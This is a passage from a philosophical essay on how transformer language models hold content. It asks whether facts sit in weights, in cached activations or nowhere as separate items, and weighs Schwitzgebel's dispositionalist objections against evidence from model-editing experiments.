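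### Cached and unused content

Egan anticipated the proposal that dispositional content corresponds to weights and occurrent content to activations in her reply to Ramsey and colleagues. She suggested that a network's learning history and connection strengths might explain its standing beliefs, while its current pattern of activation might explain the beliefs causing its behaviour on a particular occasion.

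In the simplest networks, every new input replaces the previous activations, but a transformer keeps some of them. At each token, its attention heads compute keys and values from the text so far, and later tokens use these to look up earlier information. Systems that generate text usually cache these vectors to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

Suppose a prompt begins "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and the model writes a thousand words about Laura. Vectors that encode Greg's job stay in the cache the whole time. The weight an attention head gives each earlier token depends on a score for how well that token's key matches the head's query. If the score for a token in Greg's sentence is 20 below the highest score, that token gets e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths, of the weight that the highest-scoring token gets.

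Greg's job is then in the activations but has almost no effect on what the model is writing. It would have an effect if someone asked about Greg, so it is dispositional content, although it is not in the weights.

It would be better to call content occurrent only when it is in the activations and affecting the model's current processing, rather than whenever it is in the cache. Otherwise, what is occurrent would depend on an engineering choice, because a system without a cache can produce the same text by recomputing the vectors for Greg's sentence each time it adds a token, without using them. Under this definition, content can be occurrent to different degrees, because attention to a token can be very low without being zero.

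A prompt can also contain a fact that a model never uses. Someone might paste in a contract with a 60-day notice period and ask only who signed it. The model has processed the sentence about the notice period, so the activations at that sentence probably encode it, as they encoded statements about people's jobs in Feng and colleagues' experiments. If the contract also specifies that notice begins on 1 March, the period ends on 30 April. The model may never compute that date, in which case neither the weights nor the activations contain it as a separate item.

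| Content | Where it is | Effect on the model's current processing |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan's sport, while the model answers a question about it | Activations | Strong |
| Greg's job, while the model writes about Laura | Cached activations | Almost none |
| The name of Jordan's mother, before anyone asks | Weights, if the model has learned it | None |
| The end of the notice period, before anyone asks | Nowhere as a separate item | None |

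Biases can be exceptions in the other direction too. A bias adds the same constant to a layer's calculation on every pass, so its contribution may be active for every prompt. If a bias makes common words slightly more likely, for instance, that preference is never merely dispositional.

The mapping is therefore a good approximation for facts that a model learned in training and recalls on demand. It works less well for content from the prompt, which can be dispositional even though it was never in the weights.

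### What it takes for a fact to be stored

Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists face a dilemma when they say what it means to store a belief such as "there's beer in the fridge", since nobody thinks those words are literally written in the brain. They can say that a representation is stored whenever someone has the dispositions of a believer, but then they are dispositionalists who describe their view misleadingly. Or they can make specific claims about how the mind works, but the more specific these claims are, the more likely they are to be wrong, and the less they matter for what people ordinarily want to know when they ask what someone believes.

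Under the generous definition, a fact would be stored in a language model's weights whenever the model reliably produces it. Researchers could then learn nothing from editing or decomposition about whether the fact is stored.

A definition can be stricter than this without requiring a sentence in the weights. A fact could count as stored if some component of the weights makes the model produce it in a range of contexts, and if removing that component would leave unrelated facts intact. The component could overlap with others and involve millions of weights. Bird's pattern in the toy network passes this test. The conclusion that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas fails it if the model derives that conclusion only through Texas. Removing the conclusion would require damaging the link from Dallas to Texas or the link from Texas to Austin, and the model needs those links for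 other questions, such as the one about the state containing Houston.

This definition relies on a distinction between stored and derived content that Schwitzgebel considers useless when applied to people. He imagines Cynthia, who has some Lucky Lager in her fridge. Her beliefs about it could vary in nine respects, such as the brand, the number of bottles and the shelf. Ten possibilities for each give a billion closely related beliefs. Representationalists have to say that she has stored a few of these and can derive the others, but Schwitzgebel sees no evidence for a sharp division and doubts that anyone could realistically test for one.

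Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think reaction times could help distinguish stored facts from inferred ones. If someone has stored the fact that there are eight planets but not the fact that there are fewer than 127, they should confirm the first statement faster. They accept that speed alone is not conclusive, because recalling an old password can take longer than making an easy inference.

Reaction times would not help with a standard transformer, because every forward pass has the same number of layers. But researchers can change the intermediate steps directly. Replacing Texas with California inside the model showed that it had derived its answer, which the answer alone would not have shown. Researchers have thus tested the distinction for some facts in language models, though Schwitzgebel may be right that nobody can currently test it in people.

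It is still hard to say which content the weights store. The toy association adds basketball when the model reads Jordan's name, but it doesn't specify whether he plays basketball, used to play it or owns a team. Rohweder and colleagues' small experiment with capitals and largest cities suggests that trained models may do something similar. A model might therefore store something less specific than any proposition, and form the proposition that Jordan plays basketball only when a prompt supplies the relation. This would conflict with the industrial-strength view, although the weights could still represent something about Jordan.

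Cummins could accept that every fact has a removable component and still deny that the network represents the fact, because the network executes the component and can't use it as a premise until it has produced activations. But Harry can't reason from his view of plaid ties until he retrieves it either. If his stored view counts as represented, the lack of immediate access is not a good reason to treat the weights differently.

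The disagreement about what belief consists in also remains. Schwitzgebel suggests that it may be minor in ordinary human cases, where the dispositions and the stored representations occur together. But a language model may store a fact without most of the dispositions, because only a few unusual prompts can retrieve it.
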